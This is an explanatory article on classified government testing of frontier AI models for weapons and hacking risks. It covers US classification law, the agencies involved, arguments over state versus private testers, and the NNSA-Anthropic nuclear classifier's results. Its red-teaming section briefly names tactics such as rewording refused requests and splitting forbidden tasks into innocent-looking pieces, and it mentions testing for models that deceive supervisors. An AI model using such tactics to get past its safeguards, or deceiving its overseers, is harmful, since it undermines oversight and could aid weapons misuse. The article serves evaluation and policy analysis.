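# Classified national-security testing of frontier AI models by government laboratories

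## What classified testing of AI models involves

Classified testing of AI models uses classified information, takes place in a classified setting or yields classified results. It covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Testers try to find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, or break into computer systems that matter to a country's security. Government bodies do nearly all of this testing. An early public account, Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), reports that US government nuclear specialists had been probing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet since April of that year. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

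### How evaluators test a model

Most of the methods are not secret, and companies and universities use them on the same models every day. A model evaluation is a structured measurement of what a model can do, or will do when asked, under stated conditions. The cheapest kind to run is an automated question set, in which a program sends the model hundreds or thousands of questions and scores the replies against an answer key. Evaluators can repeat the test on every new version within hours, which makes comparison easy. However, the score covers only what the question writers thought to ask, and a model that scores well may still be of little use to someone with a real task.

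In red teaming, experts pose as hostile users and try to get harmful help from the model. They follow up on partial answers, reword requests the model has refused, or break a forbidden task into pieces that look innocent. A good red team finds problems that no fixed list of questions would catch. But the results depend heavily on who the testers are and how long they spend, and failing to find a problem does not prove that none exists.

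Unlike either of these methods, an uplift study directly measures how much difference the model makes to a person. It compares people who have the model with people who have only other tools, such as a search engine. If 8 of 25 volunteers succeed at a task with the model and 5 of 25 succeed without it, the success rates are 32% and 20%, an uplift of 12 percentage points. But the standard error on that difference is also about 12 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 250 people in each group and the same success rates, the standard error falls to about 4 points and the effect is fairly clear. Good uplift studies are slow and expensive because they need so many participants.

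A proxy test is an unclassified test of a skill that stands in for a dangerous one. It can be a question set, a red-teaming exercise or an uplift study. For instance, to learn whether a model can coach a beginner through delicate laboratory work, evaluators might use harmless brewing yeast instead of a pathogen. The test is useful only if success with the yeast predicts success with the pathogen. Someone who understands the dangerous task has to judge whether it does, and in some fields the people who understand it best hold security clearances.

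### What makes a test secret

A test can involve secret information in its contents, in the knowledge its expert graders use, or in its results. Who could do the work depends on which of these are secret.

Some tests require classified facts to grade a model's answers. Suppose a navy keeps a submarine's top speed secret, and officials want to know whether a model can work it out from published photographs and shipyard records. The question could be published, but the answer key must stay secret because it contains the speed. Without the key, nobody can tell whether the model's estimate is correct or just confidently stated.

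Sometimes an expert knows a secret that isn't written down anywhere. For example, an engineer who spent a career designing government safes might rank ten suggestions from a model for opening one, all assembled from public sources. The ranking contains secret information even though the suggestions don't, because it reveals which one works. For the same reason, government staff with access to secrets generally decline to confirm or deny the accuracy of published material.

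A test that uses only public information can also produce results worth keeping secret. If a model reads the published code of a town's parking system and finds a way to cancel fines, anyone with the evaluator's report could use that method until the town repairs the fault. Any competent evaluator could run this test, and the results would need careful handling afterwards, perhaps for only a few weeks, whereas the submarine test requires access to a government secret before it can begin.

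### Secrecy by order and secrecy by statute

*A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (National Research Council, 1995) describes the two systems the United States uses to classify information. The ordinary one rests on presidential orders. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) set three levels according to the harm that officials could reasonably expect from disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. An official with authority to classify must make the decision and be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must also belong to a listed category, such as weapons of mass destruction, cryptology, or the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure.

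The order covers only information that the US government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it, so a private firm that tests a model without a government contract would normally fall outside it. A government contractor that produces information it believes needs classifying must protect the material and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

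Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if the collection reveals a connection that the separate items do not. For example, a set of two hundred questions drawn from open textbooks could show which steps of a process the government thinks are hard.

Under Obama's order, a person can see classified information only if they have a favourable decision on eligibility (commonly called a security clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. A need to know means that an official has determined that the person requires the specific information to perform or assist in "a lawful and authorized governmental function". A commercial interest does not qualify, so a firm that audits models for developers or insurers would have to persuade an agency that its work assists such a function.

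A company also needs a facility clearance, which is the government's decision that it may have access to classified information. The decision involves checks on the company's ownership and senior managers. A government agency, or a contractor that already holds a clearance, has to sponsor the company for a particular piece of work, so the company cannot apply on its own.

The second system, created by the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, covers nuclear secrets, which the executive order expressly leaves to that Act. Their legal category is Restricted Data, defined in *What is the purpose of this part?*, a page of the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. Restricted Data includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy,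 except data the government has declassified or moved to another category. New information that fits the definition counts as classified until the Department of Energy's director of classification rules on it.

Read literally, the definition of Restricted Data (RD) would cover much of physics, but in practice officials start from a list of presumptions, which the eCFR's *How is information initially determined to be RD?* sets out. They presume that detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in making nuclear material are secret, and that basic science, general descriptions of production processes and the generic effects of nuclear weapons are open. The director must also consider whether the information is already so widely known that classifying it would damage the credibility of the classification system, and cannot classify information if there is significant doubt about the need for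 secrecy.

### Can a private person create a nuclear secret?

The definition of Restricted Data does not mention who produced the data. Information that fits the definition is therefore secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person never saw a government document. Lawyers call this doctrine "born secret" or "born classified." Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, give the example of a student who works out such information independently.

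The best-known test of the doctrine came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. In court, the government argued that the secret parts would still be Restricted Data even if they were Morland's own original work, according to briefs quoted in a New York Law Journal column. As Parker (2023) recounts in *United States v. Progressive Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publication, but other people then put the same information into newspapers. The government gave up, the appeals court vacated the injunction, and the magazine printed the article that November. The doctrine had won only a preliminary ruling from one trial judge, and the case ended before a higher court decided whether the doctrine was compatible with the constitutional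 protection of free speech.

The government has since narrowed its practice. Secrecy News (2001) reports that after public-interest groups criticised "privately generated Restricted Data", the Department of Energy adopted a rule in 1998 that only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can decide to classify such information. The rule remains in the current regulations, according to the eCFR. The decision must be in writing, the two officials cannot delegate it, and the department must announce it publicly without giving details. The department has used the power at least once, on SILEX, an Australian process for enriching uranium, and the owners did not object.

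It is unclear how this fits with the presumption that new nuclear information is classified from the start. A private person's discovery may be unclassified until the Secretary signs, or it may already be classified, in which case the signature only confirms its status. The regulations may also be temporary. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule in May 2026 under which they would lapse five years after 13 July 2026, unless the department extends them or withdraws the rule in response to adverse comments. The Act would stay in force even if the regulations lapsed.

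Zhang and Henderson think an AI model can probably produce Restricted Data. In their view, a model that combines public sources into weapon instructions may well be communicating Restricted Data. They add that if such information can be retrieved from a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download, the weights themselves might be born secret. If the developer can filter the model's outputs, perhaps only those outputs would be born secret. The two rely on the *Progressive* ruling, which they acknowledge does not bind other courts. The Act's criminal penalties also require intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of legal limits on dangerous AI, treats the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research itself.

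The doctrine is unsettled, but it still gives private firms a reason to avoid nuclear questions, regardless of their competence. An evaluator without a clearance who presses a model hard on weapon design could end up with a transcript that the government regards as Restricted Data, even though no secret went into the test.

Britain's *Government Security Classifications Policy Quick Read* lists three tiers, OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, and most government information is in the lowest. People need more vetting to work with more sensitive information, according to the Institute for Government. The usual levels are Security Check for regular work with SECRET material and Developed Vetting for regular work with TOP SECRET. Companies that hold such material on their premises need a Facility Security Clearance.

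### The government bodies

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear stockpile, leads work on nuclear and radiological risks from AI. It can call on the department's 17 national laboratories (Department of Energy, *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*, 2024), which include the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Although these are called government laboratories, contractors run nearly all of them on the government's behalf.

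The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and makes codes for the US government, handles testing of models' hacking ability. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 requires the NSA's director to determine which models exceed a classified threshold.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department's model-testing unit and the companies' main point of contact. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but does not specify how many involved classified work. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across the government who take part in tests and give feedback on them. The British counterpart is the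 AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is part of the science and technology ministry and tests frontier models before and after release.

### A classified test from start to finish

Agencies publish little about their procedures. The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), a directive since rescinded, gives the fullest outline. Its requirements for NNSA's nuclear testing included automated evaluations with regular updates, an interface for human red teams, and technical and legal arrangements for moving models quickly and securely into government facilities.

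The model first has to be moved onto a classified system, because a classified question typed into a public chatbot would be stored on the company's ordinary servers. The developer either hands over a copy of the weights, which may be the most valuable thing it owns, or installs the model in a commercial data centre that the government has approved for classified work. Lawyers have to settle who may look at the model and what happens to the copy. Equipment that has held classified material generally stays under government control, so the developer is unlikely to get the copy back.

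Evaluators then have to decide which version of the model to test. Tests with safeguards in place (the refusals and filters that stop or detect misuse) show what an ordinary user could get out of the model, while tests without them show what it can do if someone defeats the safeguards or steals the weights. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. Biden also called for tests of models after fine-tuning (further training on selected material), since a determined adversary might do the same. A result from one version is weak evidence about another, because a model that refuses every question may lack the relevant knowledge or may have a great deal of it behind effective safeguards.

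The questioning is much like that in unclassified testing, with automated question sets running alongside red teamers who type their own prompts. Clearances matter most in grading. A cleared expert checks whether an answer is correct, whether it goes beyond what a competent person could find in a library, and whether it would save an adversary time. A wrong answer can still be worrying if it suggests a productive approach. The score sheet usually becomes classified too, because anyone who restates or summarises classified information has to carry its markings over to the new document.

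The last step is deciding what to tell the developer, whose engineers mostly lack clearances. Telling them that the model answered question 14 correctly may disclose a secret to anyone who has seen the answer. Officials can instead name a broad subject in which the model needs stronger safeguards, give an overall judgement, or brief the few employees who hold clearances. Obama's order encourages agencies to put the secret portion of a document in a separate addendum so that the rest can circulate, though the rest is not always useful to an engineer. Under Biden's scheme, the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, passed the findings to the developer so that each company had one main contact instead of several agencies.

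### What private firms do now

Private assurance is the testing, auditing or certification of AI models by organisations that are neither the developer nor the government. The field is small and varied. METR, a non-profit, measures how long and complex a task a model can complete without human help. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model will deceive its supervisors, Irregular tests models' hacking skills, and SecureBio writes question sets on practical virology. Certification bodies and accountancy firms audit how a company manages its AI work, for example against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the company's procedures more than any one model's abilities.

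Most of this testing happens at the developer's invitation, and the developer decides which version of the model the evaluators see, for how long, and often what they may publish. The vast majority of the work is unclassified. Developers already use question sets, red teams, uplift studies and proxy tests, and on some subjects their staff know as much as anyone in government. But they do not ordinarily have the classified answer keys, the secure computers on which to run a model against them, or an agency's determination that they need to know the classified information.

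## Three views on who should do this testing

Governments could give private firms the classified answer keys, secure computers and permission they now lack. People disagree about whether governments should do so, and about whether some part of model testing, the "state-only core", would have to stay with government even then. Some of the disagreement arises because "state-only" can refer to staffing, control or custody.

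### Three meanings of "state-only"

Three claims can be made about the government's role in a test: that only government employees run it (staffing), that only a government may authorise it and set its terms (control), and that only a government may hold the full result (custody). Any of these can be true while the others are false.

The US government controls access to nuclear secrets but does not require the people who handle them to be government employees. Under the Atomic Energy Act (OpenJurist's *42 USC 2165*), a contractor must agree in writing to give no one access to Restricted Data until federal investigators have reported on that person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the government has determined that access would not endanger national defence. The official text on govinfo sets much the same condition for the government's own nuclear staff. An approved employee of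 the company that runs Los Alamos can therefore work on warhead designs that are ordinarily closed to a civil servant without approval.

The government can also control secret information without being its only holder. Under the rules in eCFR's *Permits for Access to Restricted Data*, an American company with a use for secret information on civil nuclear energy can apply to the government for a permit and, if its staff have clearances, use that information in its own business. These permits exclude Top Secret material and anything on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, so an AI auditor could not use one to get the answers to a weapons test. For that, the auditor would normally have to work for the government under contract.

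A private evaluator could also lose the right to keep a test result if the Secretary of Energy ruled that the transcript was Restricted Data. The government would then have a claim to custody of the result, even if it had not ordered, approved, staffed or controlled the test.

Even if the only people who can run a difficult chemical test work for a ministry, a developer could borrow them for a week, choose what they test and keep the only copy of their report.

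### What could make the state's role permanent

The state's role can rest on law, on knowledge or merely on practice, and some of these foundations will last longer than others.

The Atomic Energy Act is the strongest legal support, because only Congress can change it, but it covers only nuclear information. The NSA's role in testing hacking ability comes from Executive Order 14409, which a later president could revoke. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not forbid others from testing the same models, and it states that its testing provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

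A government's advantage in knowledge can last longer than a law. The United States has learned from exploding nuclear weapons, and no company can repeat those experiments. Threat intelligence (what spies and investigators have learned about hostile groups and states) goes out of date much faster, so a government keeps that advantage only while it continues to collect intelligence.

Other arrangements are just current practice. The commerce secretary made CAISI the companies' main contact, and a different secretary could give that job to another agency or a contractor. CAISI's agreements with developers are also easy to change. NIST reports that the parties have already renegotiated the earlier ones to reflect new directives.

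### The case for testing by the state

People who want the state to do the testing itself can point to the auditing of other dangerous industries. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and nuclear power plant computer systems. It rates each on how badly a failure could hurt outsiders, how uncertain the risks are, how costly it is to verify a company's claims and how sensitive the information is. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where these ratings were high. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials assess only the auditors.

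Tests for weapons risks would plausibly rate high on all four. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in AI tests that concern national security, require access to a model's inner workings and involve sensitive information.

The law strengthens the argument for government testing of nuclear weapons risks. eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data* forbids people with access to nuclear secrets from confirming suspected secrets in published material. An audit firm therefore cannot hire a serving weapons scientist to mark a model's answers part-time, because marking an answer correct would amount to the same kind of confirmation.

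Intelligence matters for a different reason: how dangerous a model's help is depends on who might use it and what they are missing. If an agency knows that a hostile group has money and equipment but keeps failing at one step, the model's skill at that step matters far more than its average score. An evaluator who doesn't know about the group would have no reason to focus on that step.

An auditor that the developer selects and pays has a reason to be lenient, because it hopes to be selected again. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, cites the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so an auditor that offends one of them loses a large share of the market. The paper also reports that today's evaluators rely on developers'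 goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, evidence that carries more weight because the paper favours private auditing.

Stein and colleagues note that a test that finds serious flaws in a model can also reveal ways to misuse it, and that sensitive results could end up in the training data of later models. On this view, a thorough report on a model's weapons knowledge is partly a set of instructions, so as few organisations as possible should hold it.

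Some developers agree that they need the government's help with this testing. Anthropic wrote that the sensitivity of nuclear weapons information makes these risks hard to evaluate "for a private company acting alone". In December 2024, OpenAI reported that it had used no classified information in its nuclear tests of o1 and that this limited what it could assess. It said a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the expertise for national-security testing as "uniquely held" by bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI and the agencies they work with. Microsoft was announcing agreements with both bodies at the time, which gave it a reason to speak well of them.

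These statements are good evidence that developers cannot do the work alone, but they don't show that a cleared contractor couldn't do the government's share. The NSA's ambitions don't show this either. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on the agency's key role in the new voluntary testing programme, but giving the NSA access need not exclude anyone else.

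The comparison of industries has a similar gap, because Stein and colleagues recorded who does the auditing but not how well the audits work. The pattern may therefore reflect what governments prefer more than what succeeds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of policy proposals, describes Stein and colleagues as favouring public auditors with security clearances for critical risks, but their own list of suitable testers also includes outside experts appointed by a public body.

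### The case for cleared private testers

The second view accepts that the state must control the secrets, but not that government employees must do the testing. If the government trusts a contractor's employees with warhead designs, it can presumably trust them to grade a chatbot's answers about warheads.

The practical argument is that governments struggle to do this work well. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that most governments find it hard to recruit and keep enough specialists, and to adapt as fast as the companies do. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. A contractor can often pay more than the civil service and hire faster, although the wait for security clearances would reduce that advantage.

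*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a system "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen", much like financial auditing. Private auditors would examine the companies, while public authorities would set minimum standards, accredit or supervise the auditors and punish negligent work. The proposal covers AI audits in general, where much of the sensitive material belongs to the companies. If it were applied to classified tests, the government would have to give private auditors access to its secrets as well as some of its authority.

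Another argument is against giving one agency too much power. If the same agency writes a test, runs it and decides what the result means, nobody is in a position to tell it that the test is bad. The NSA may also want to use a model that is good at hacking, which gives it an interest beyond measuring the danger. Spreading the work across institutions with different incentives makes it more likely that someone will notice a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are privately run but work mainly for a government sponsor, and leaving the final decision to cleared agencies.

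Supporters can answer the objection about paid auditors by having a public body appoint and pay the auditor, who would then, at least in principle, win repeat work by being thorough. Stein and colleagues accept this reasoning but warn that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest in practice, for example because they also sell consulting services. An organisation that depends on one government department also has a conflict of interest, because it may be much less willing to criticise that department's benchmark than a developer's model.

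### The case for open testing

Advocates of open testing can point out that little of the work involves secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* sorts the risks into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Deliberate misuse includes fraud and disinformation as well as weapons. A tester does not need a security clearance to find out whether a model deceives its users or deletes their files.

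Less of the testing for nuclear risks may need to be secret than it seems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) raises the possibility of testing for threats to civilian nuclear sites without classified information, though its experts thought weapons themselves would be hard to study without it. This supports one part of the case for openness, but only for threats to civilian sites.

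Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, officials treat a score of 70% as the danger line, and ten answers in the key are wrong. A model that earns 138 marks scores 69%, just below the line. If it answered six of those ten questions correctly but got no credit, its true score is 144 marks, or 72%, and officials have misjudged it. Any graduate student who knows the subject can spot a bad answer when the questions are public, but only people with clearances can when they are secret, and those people may be few and busy.

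Publishing everything has a drawback too, because developers may end up including the questions in their training data, and later models will then score well from memory. Private evaluators often deal with this without classification, by withholding the questions and describing the method.

The argument about trust is more about the evaluation criteria than the test questions. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* contends that Executive Order 14409 should have created a public evaluation standard, which would have strengthened trust and legal certainty. It argues that the order instead strengthened intelligence agencies and a handful of powerful companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from late June, called the supposedly voluntary programme a licensing regime in practice. It pointed to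 the administration's withdrawal of public access to Anthropic's Fable model and to limits on the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and complained that not even the administration knew what a developer had to do to win approval. The order's text disclaims any such licensing, but that will do little to reassure a developer waiting for permission.

Outsiders have had to sue for basic information. In September 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism of how little they had revealed about their tests of frontier models. Later that month, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that the campaign group Protect Democracy had obtained 132 pages through a records request and a lawsuit. Marcus described the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

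Officials could answer much of this criticism by publishing the rules for passing while keeping the tests themselves secret. They might object that a published threshold would help developers stay just under it, or would show an adversary which abilities worry the government. That concern is reasonable for a detailed threshold, but weaker for the general procedure, the appeal process or the names of the bodies that decide.

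Some supporters of openness want more limited changes. Senator Ted Budd's office, in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks for publication "to the extent possible" while endorsing the NSA's expertise.

Classification is only one reason the public learns so little about these tests, so moving them out of government would not by itself make the results public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Private testing can be just as opaque. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that evaluators typically work under confidential contracts and that developers sometimes do not name them.

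### Where the views agree

The table sets out how each view answers the questions of staffing, control and custody.

| View | Must government staff run the test? | Must government authorise and control it? | Must government alone hold the full result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by the state | Yes, where it depends on state secrets | Yes | Yes, though developers need a usable summary |
| Cleared private testers | No | Yes | No, the cleared testers hold it too |
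| Open testing | No, for most tests | Only where a test needs secrets | Only details that would help an attacker |

The three positions are closer than their labels suggest. None requires a government to publish weapon designs or leaves a developer as the only judge of its own model. Stein and colleagues, who make the best scholarly case for public testing, would let private firms, under public oversight, audit a company's management and security and run tests that need only a model's inputs and outputs. They also suggest that officials, publicly appointed experts and senior staff from the developer could work as one team on the most sensitive tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that private firms do most of the work, but it considers a purely private system inadequate.

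The remaining dispute is about a fairly small group of tests that probe deeply whether a model can help with weapons or hacking, and that may depend on information only a government has.

### Where they part

The choice between the three views depends mostly on four questions of fact:

- Do secrets change the test results? If cleared experts with classified answer keys rate a model much as outsiders with textbooks do, the state's knowledge adds little. The two groups might agree about biology and disagree about nuclear weapons, so each field needs its own answer.
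- Can a private body be both cleared and independent? It needs a government sponsor to get the clearance and, under voluntary testing, a developer's cooperation to get the model. Either could put pressure on it.
- Can people use and check secret results? Engineers without clearances have to fix the model. An insurer or a foreign regulator has to decide how much weight to give a finding when it cannot see the evidence.
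- Will governments keep up the work? A legal monopoly on testing is little use in a year when the responsible office has lost its staff or received new priorities, and private testers who have never had access to the secrets could not quickly take over.

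## What the nuclear weapons agency adds to tests of AI models

Nuclear weapons are the area where AI testing is most likely to include work that only the government can do, because both the law and long experience favour the government there. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has used that experience to test Anthropic's Claude models since April 2024. The agency's findings are secret, but Anthropic has described how they led to a safeguard on its commercial chatbot, so outsiders can follow most of the process and see which steps needed the agency.

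### Testing Claude in a top secret environment

NNSA started with Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released to the public the month before. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, according to Axios. Agency staff with the expertise to judge the model's answers red teamed it in a top secret environment, looking for ways to make it help with a nuclear weapon.

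The pilot ran until February 2025 and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out in June 2024. The public could use both models while NNSA was still testing them, so passing the tests was not a condition of release. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, but it told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". Her claim is hard to dispute for the task of deciding whether an answer about a weapon is correct. It is much less obvious for the rest of the work, which private red teams also do.

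NNSA and Anthropic kept working together after the pilot, and by August 2025 they had completed a year of red teaming. In *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, Salem (2026) reported that President Trump had since directed federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology.

### What Biden's memorandum asked of the agency

In October 2024, six months after the tests began, Biden gave NNSA a standing duty to test frontier models. The national security memorandum that created this duty has since been rescinded. It put the Commerce Department in charge of voluntary unclassified tests for hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons, and relied on other agencies for classified ones. For nuclear risk, the Department of Energy, acting mainly through NNSA, was to lead both the unclassified and the classified tests.

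NNSA's role in the testing went further than secrecy strictly requires, because nobody needs a clearance to ask a chatbot about textbook reactor physics. The practical reason was that NNSA's staff can tell when a conversation has moved from textbook physics into Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear secrets, which people who have never seen those secrets can't always do.

The memorandum set a series of deadlines:

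- Within 120 days, by late February 2025, the department was to seek to develop the ability to test models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks. Its facilities had to be able to run tests that used Restricted Data and classified information about threats.
- Within 180 days, by late April, it was to complete its first evaluations of a frontier model, taking no more than 30 days from the moment NNSA received the model at an appropriate level of classification.
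- Within 270 days, by late July, and at least once a year after that, it was to report to the President on every model it had tested.

The 30-day limit began only when NNSA had the model in a usable form, so it did not include any weeks spent on legal agreements and secure transfer. The agency then had another 30 days to send its results to the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. A warning could therefore take 60 days to reach the office that would pass it on to the developer. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and released Mythos 5.2 in November, so at that pace a finding could arrive just as the next model replaced the one tested. Testing was also voluntary, and these clauses did not require developers to wait for the results.

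The annual report had to summarise the findings for each model, recommend any corrective action and judge whether the testing methods were good enough. The corrective action could include steps to prevent the unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. Officials were evidently preparing for the possibility Zhang and Henderson describe, that a chatbot itself discloses a nuclear secret. The memorandum did not ask for a public version of the report, and neither the White House nor the department has released one.

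### How secret findings became a commercial safeguard

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had built a classifier with NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories. The classifier separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

Building it was awkward because NNSA could not show Anthropic its classified weapons knowledge, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations and could not show them to NNSA. Anthropic described this as a harder problem than the engineering.

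NNSA began by turning its red-teaming findings into a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it. An indicator can be less secret than the finding behind it because it identifies a worrying question without giving the answer.

Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff then turned the list into a classifier that could detect worrying nuclear questions in real time. To test it without using anything customers had written, they created more than 300 synthetic prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. They based the prompts on examples from NNSA and gave each one an expected label, harmful or benign.

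Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked whether the scores matched the labels. Anthropic revised the classifier in response to their comments, and Anthropic and NNSA repeated the process. Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's real traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards.

| Step | Who did it | Did it need nuclear secrets? |
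|---|---|---|
| Red teaming the model | NNSA | Yes, to judge the answers |
| Choosing the risk indicators | NNSA | Probably, though Anthropic could see the finished list |
| Building the classifier | Anthropic | No |
| Writing the test prompts | Anthropic, from NNSA's examples | No |
| Checking the results | NNSA | Perhaps, for the difficult cases |
| Monitoring real conversations | Anthropic | No |

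Half of the steps needed no nuclear secrets, so in principle a private assurance firm could do them for other developers if NNSA let it use the list. Anthropic offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies. However, the "shareable" list may not be public. Anthropic wrote only that its own team could receive it, and NNSA might impose conditions on anyone else.

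A list that outsiders can see may also have to omit some questions or describe them vaguely, because merely marking them as worrying would tell an expert something new. The classifier and any test prompts based on the list would then have the same gap. An NNSA reviewer might notice it but be unable to explain it to Anthropic's engineers. The published scores therefore measure how well the classifier matches what NNSA could share, which may be somewhat less than what it knows.

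It is also unclear how much the secret information improved the classifier. Experts could list worrying nuclear topics from open literature, and some developers have recruited suitable experts. For its nuclear tests of o1 in 2024, OpenAI recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear subjects, chosen for their experience in industry and government, and let them question a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse. A similar group could write its own indicators, Anthropic could build a second classifier from them, and NNSA could test both classifiers on new prompts. If the two did equally well, the secret information would have added little to this safeguard, though it might still be essential for judging the model's answers. Nobody has published such a comparison, although it would be fairly cheap.

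### How much the test results prove

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful synthetic prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. The remaining 5.2% of harmful prompts passed as benign, an error that lets dangerous conversations through. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally reported that benign conversations had been labelled as harmful, an error that would put innocent users under suspicion. Axios later corrected the article.

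Anthropic's announcement does not give the number of prompts of each kind, but simple arithmetic on the percentages gives an estimate. All of the errors were missed harmful prompts, so the overall error rate of 3.8% must equal 5.2% multiplied by the share of prompts that were harmful:

harmful share = 3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 73%

Out of 300 prompts, about 220 would be harmful and 80 benign, with 11 or 12 misses. The true counts may differ slightly, because the total was "more than 300" and rounding in the published figures means the harmful share could be anywhere from 71% to 75%.

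Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare, though Anthropic took the classifier's perfect score on them to suggest that it would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of benign conversations has a 45% chance of flagging none of 80. If the false-positive rate is p, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − p)^80, which falls to 5% when p is about 3.7%. By the usual statistical standard, the result is compatible with any rate from zero to about 3.7%.

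The test left the classifier's false-alarm rate uncertain, and the difference between 0% and 3.7% matters a great deal when harmful conversations are rare. If ten of a million conversations were harmful, a classifier with a detection rate of 94.8% would catch nine or ten of them. It would raise no false alarms at a rate of 0%, but about 37,000 at 3.7%.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per million conversations | Share of flagged conversations that are harmful |
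|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | About 37,000 | About 1 in 3,900 |
| 1% | About 10,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | About 1 in 110 |
| 0.001% | About 10 | About 1 in 2 |

All four rates are consistent with a perfect score on 80 benign prompts. Anthropic would need a perfect score on about 300,000 such prompts to show that the rate is no higher than the one in the bottom row.

The top row probably overstates false alarms, because the benign test prompts were presumably about nuclear subjects, while most real conversations are about things like recipes and spreadsheets, which are unlikely to be mistaken for weapons research. Suppose only 10,000 of the million conversations touch on anything nuclear, and the classifier never flags the others. A 3.7% rate would then produce about 370 false alarms, and about one flagged conversation in 40 would be harmful. That many false alarms would be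 manageable if a second system checked each flagged conversation, but not if the company suspended every user whose conversation the classifier flagged.

Anthropic also has a second system, called hierarchical summarization, which reviews flagged conversations together and so has more context than the classifier. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events, and the second system correctly classed them as harmless. If it cleared 99% of the 370 false alarms in the example, about four would remain, alongside the nine or ten real cases. The second system could also wrongly clear a harmful conversation, and Anthropic's announcement gives no error rate for it.

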